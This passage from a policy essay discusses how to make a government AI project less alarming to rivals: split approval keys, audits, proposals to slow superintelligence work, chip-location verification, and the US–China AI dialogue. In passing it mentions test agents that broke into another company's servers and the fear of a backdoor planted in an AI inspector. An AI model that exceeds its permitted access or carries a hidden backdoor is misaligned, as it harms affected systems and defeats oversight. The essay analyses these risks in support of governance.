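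The government could also divide authority over the project. In Harris and Harris's plan, three leaders would approve the riskiest training runs, but all three would presumably answer to the same president. A safer plan would give one of those approvals to a board that the president could not dismiss. Nuclear weapons have locks and procedures that prevent any one person from using them, and a laboratory could likewise split the digital key to its model weights between its director and the board, so that neither could release a model alone. During a crisis, the board would still face enormous pressure to agree.

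Published audits would also reassure rivals somewhat. Beijing has little reason to believe the Pentagon's promises, but it could see whether auditors criticised the project and whether the Pentagon changed the project in response.

### Proposals to slow the race

Audits and inspections can make an isolated project less alarming, but they don't end the race. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted an international agreement to stop anyone from building it until it can be built safely. In July 2026, the research group AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence to 2040, which Axios describes in *First look*. Vice President JD Vance has read the group's earlier essay, *AI 2027*. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for companies and governments to pace the development of frontier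 models, and the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI.

| Arrangement | What it restrains | How others could check | Military use | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence | Tracking AI chips and checking what they do | Limited mainly through the models that armed forces could obtain | A draft that, by the researchers' own account, lacked political support |
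| AI Futures plan | The speed of research towards superintelligence | Companies disclose everything except model weights | No separate rule in Axios' account | A proposal |
| Amodei's call | The pace of frontier development | Outside evaluators work inside the companies | Democracies keep as large a lead as possible | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators |
| US–China dialogue | Nothing binding so far | No published method | A spoken understanding that people stay involved | First session held in September |

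The MIRI draft would restrain development most. If it worked, no laboratory would have a next-generation system to contain, and armed forces would have no reason to fear that a rival was about to field one. It would have to cover military computers, since a state could otherwise move its largest training runs to an army base.

The AI Futures plan is closer to staged development, because several companies in several countries would keep building better systems slowly and openly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the plan with five others, wants outsiders to be able to check a company's work. Such checks would make an isolated project less frightening, but disclosing research methods would also help rivals catch up. The plan therefore depends on a "verified slowdown" that binds both the United States and China. Trump told a summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes "any form of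 globalist regulation", according to VOA. Kokotajlo thinks the right policy is worth recommending even to people who will probably ignore it.

Amodei's first step is to admit evaluators, which companies can do immediately because it needs no treaty. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI could report shortcuts that outsiders would never see, but they could do little if a government wanted a model sooner. Amodei also wants democracies to keep a large lead over China, so the Chinese government may doubt that a pause which preserves that lead is meant to protect both countries.

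### How each side could check the other

AI chips are easier to monitor than ideas. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips in buildings visible in satellite images. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory, then visit data centres to confirm that none had gone missing.

Inspectors could also locate chips by timing signals sent to them, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A signal in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer at a known location sends a signal to a chip and receives a reply four milliseconds later, the round trip is at most 800 kilometres, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the computer. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. With several such measurements, inspectors could usually tell which country a chip was in.

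But a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing. Human inspectors would learn too many secrets, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could read a facility's code and commands and report only whether the facility was building a forbidden model. They describe the idea as speculative. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting system, and each would suspect the other of having planted a backdoor in it.

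Military use of AI is harder to check than training. A training run can occupy a large data centre for months, while a finished model needs far less hardware and can run on a classified network that no foreign inspector will enter. China might confirm that the United States was not training any model above an agreed size without knowing whether an army headquarters was using a general model to plan operations. This is a serious weakness of staged, contained development, because its central promise is about what armed forces use.

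### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China began their talks on AI with little trust. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported that the two governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California in 2023, and that at a meeting in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing sees American proposals for limits as a trap. Even so, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Trump's officials showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

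At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House fact sheet that AFP quotes in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) give substantially the same account. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of their trade talks. That gives it senior attention, but neither man commands the military forces whose use of AI worries the other country.

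The incident channel could help most after a containment failure. If American test agents broke into Chinese servers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a call within hours could prevent retaliation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. But the channel would not reassure a rival that feared a system working as its owner intended.

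Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This part of the dialogue is the most relevant to staged development, because if each government knew which tests the other required before fielding a model, it could judge the other's program on more specific evidence than satellite pictures.

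After the meeting, Bessent announced an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, no written statement from the talks includes that understanding, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. KJZZ reported that Trump also promised "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details.

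The understanding doesn't define "major" or "involved". An officer who approves a machine's target list every 20 seconds is involved, although he can't have checked it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend. The understanding also sets no limit on how soon a model may enter service, so both countries could comply fully while fielding new general models on the day of their release.

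More ambitious agreements may have to wait. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

The eighth premise is therefore reasonable for a project whose existence, size and rules are public, and whose auditors answer to someone outside it. It is much harder to defend if the project is fully secret, because that would frighten rivals and give a few people at home power that nobody could check. The United States can publish its rules and appoint auditors without waiting for China, but it cannot yet prove to China that it is not already running a general model on its classified networks.
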